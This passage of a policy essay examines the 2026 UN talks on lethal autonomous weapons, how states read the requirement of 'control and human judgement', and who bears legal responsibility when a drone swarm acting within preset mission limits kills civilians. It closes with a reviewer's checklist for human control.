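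The experts adopted their final report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3) by consensus on 4 September 2026. When the chair presented it a few days later, he described a requirement of control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law applicable in armed conflict, with measures that specify how people exercise it (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, transcript).

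The last week of talks weakened the text. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames Russia and the United States, among others, for insisting on changes. The text lost its references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability and ethical considerations. For the argument about limits, predictability is the worst loss because the third premise depends on it. The chair's summary keeps a milder requirement that states be able to understand a weapon's anticipated effects in different circumstances. Human Rights Watch does not list limits on time, space and number of engagements among the deletions, so they probably survived in some form.

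The experts also changed "human judgement and control" in earlier drafts to "control and human judgment" in the final text. In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement delivered on 1 September, Bonnie Docherty had urged states to attach "human" to both words. The new order could matter a great deal for geofences, because someone might claim that a geofence supplies the "control" and a person need only supply some judgement. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because, in its view, the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. If other states share Greece's reading, a geofence can help a person exercise control but cannot replace that person.

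Turkey gave a more permissive reading on 4 September. It understood one part of the paragraph on control as not ruling out autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human authorised beforehand. It also said that the text creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. This is compatible with the chair's view, because a swarm that picks targets within a class can be autonomous, as the chair said, and still be permitted under Turkey's reading. The functions Turkey named were self-protection and navigation, but it introduced them with "including", which leaves room for a swarm that searches for vehicles to attack. A state that wanted to use such a swarm could cite Turkey's statement only as one country's interpretation.

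The convention's review conference ended early on 21 November with a two-year mandate to "elaborate" an instrument. Experts will recommend whether it should be binding, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports. Some delegations had refused the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The month before, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly. But the convention works by consensus, so any country can block an agreement, as the Associated Press explains in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. Until at least 2028, commanders will probably have no treaty that settles whether limits set in advance are enough.

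### Who may decide that limits are enough

The United States avoids the word "control". Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that this does not require manual control, and that the appropriate level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. Its *Defense Primer* notes that, contrary to some news reports, US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. Under this policy, a set of mission limits could be enough if the directive's senior reviewers agreed. The overdue update of the directive may change its wording.

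In Geneva, the US has consistently opposed fixed wordings such as "meaningful human control", according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. Russia told the other parties in September that human control is an important element in complying with the law, but that states should decide on its specific forms. Each government could therefore declare that a geofence and a timer are enough human control. Both countries argue that existing law is sufficient, Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*.

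The ICRC also wants mission limits, but only for weapons that would still be allowed after two bans. It would prohibit systems whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain, and systems that target people. Its proposed wording for the second ban covers any weapon triggered by the presence or proximity of a person. The example swarm attacks vehicles, so that ban would not cover it, but the ICRC would still restrict it to targets that are military by nature. Article 36 also supports a ban on targeting people, but stresses that this would not be enough.

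In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch objects that the December draft would require states to ensure control but would not explicitly prohibit weapons that inherently lack it. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, argues in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that meaningful responsibility is possible only with meaningful control.

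All sides in this dispute accept that limits have some use, but they disagree about whether each state may judge for itself that its limits amount to control. Leaving that judgment to states has a practical advantage, because limits that work for a swarm over an empty sea may fail over a town. But a state under military pressure would then be judging its own weapon, and outsiders would have no common standard to hold it to.

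### When the swarm obeyed a bad limit

The earlier strike that killed the family sheltering beside an armoured vehicle stayed within every limit. The December draft would make states and individuals responsible for their decisions, because responsibility cannot be transferred to machines. That rules out blaming the swarm but leaves open which person should be held responsible for the deaths.

Obedience to the limits is no defence for the commander, who chose them. The law asks whether the commander did everything feasible to protect civilians with the information available, and a bad choice of area can violate that duty. Other people may share the blame:

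| Bad choice | Who made it | What they should have checked |
|---|---|---|
| Area that includes a busy road | Commander | Expected traffic at that hour |
| Outdated outline of a hospital | Staff who keep the records | Recent images and reports |
| Misleading false-alarm rate | Manufacturer and testers | Results in similar places |
| Old mission file for a new area | Planner | Every limit in the file |

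Criminal guilt is harder to establish. The statute of the International Criminal Court makes it a war crime to launch an attack intentionally, knowing that the civilian harm will be clearly excessive. A commander who never asked about traffic may have been careless but did not know. This gives commanders a reason not to read the error budget, since reading it would give them that knowledge. Armed forces can punish carelessness under their own rules, as the US military did after Kunduz without bringing criminal charges. They can also require the commander to sign the estimate of wrongful strikes before launch, which removes the excuse of not knowing. The state is responsible for what its forces do even if no court convicts anyone.

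The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that it may be unfair to hold anyone responsible for what a sufficiently autonomous weapon does. Mission limits narrow this gap in responsibility, because somebody chose the road, the threshold and the 45 minutes, but they do not close it. If five people each make a slightly optimistic estimate, the combination can be disastrous even though none of them did anything outrageous. The commander is the obvious person to check the combination, but holding the commander responsible for a false-alarm rate that the manufacturer misstated would only provide someone to blame.

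### Questions for a reviewer

Anyone who claims that a set of limits keeps a swarm under human control should be able to answer yes to these questions:

1. Has a named person judged that everything the limits allow the swarm to attack, in this area and at this hour, is a lawful target?
2. Has that person seen an estimate of how many strikes will hit something else, and accepted it in writing?
3. Has someone who did not write the limits searched for a flight that obeys all of them and still does unacceptable harm?
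4. Will every limit on force still hold if each drone loses contact and its satellite signal?
5. Is a person, and never the software, the only one who can loosen a limit?
6. Will the attacks stop, without any message getting through, before the information behind the limits is too old to trust?
7. Will records that survive the strikes show who set each limit and why each drone attacked?
8. Can the commander explain why it was not feasible for a person to approve each strike?
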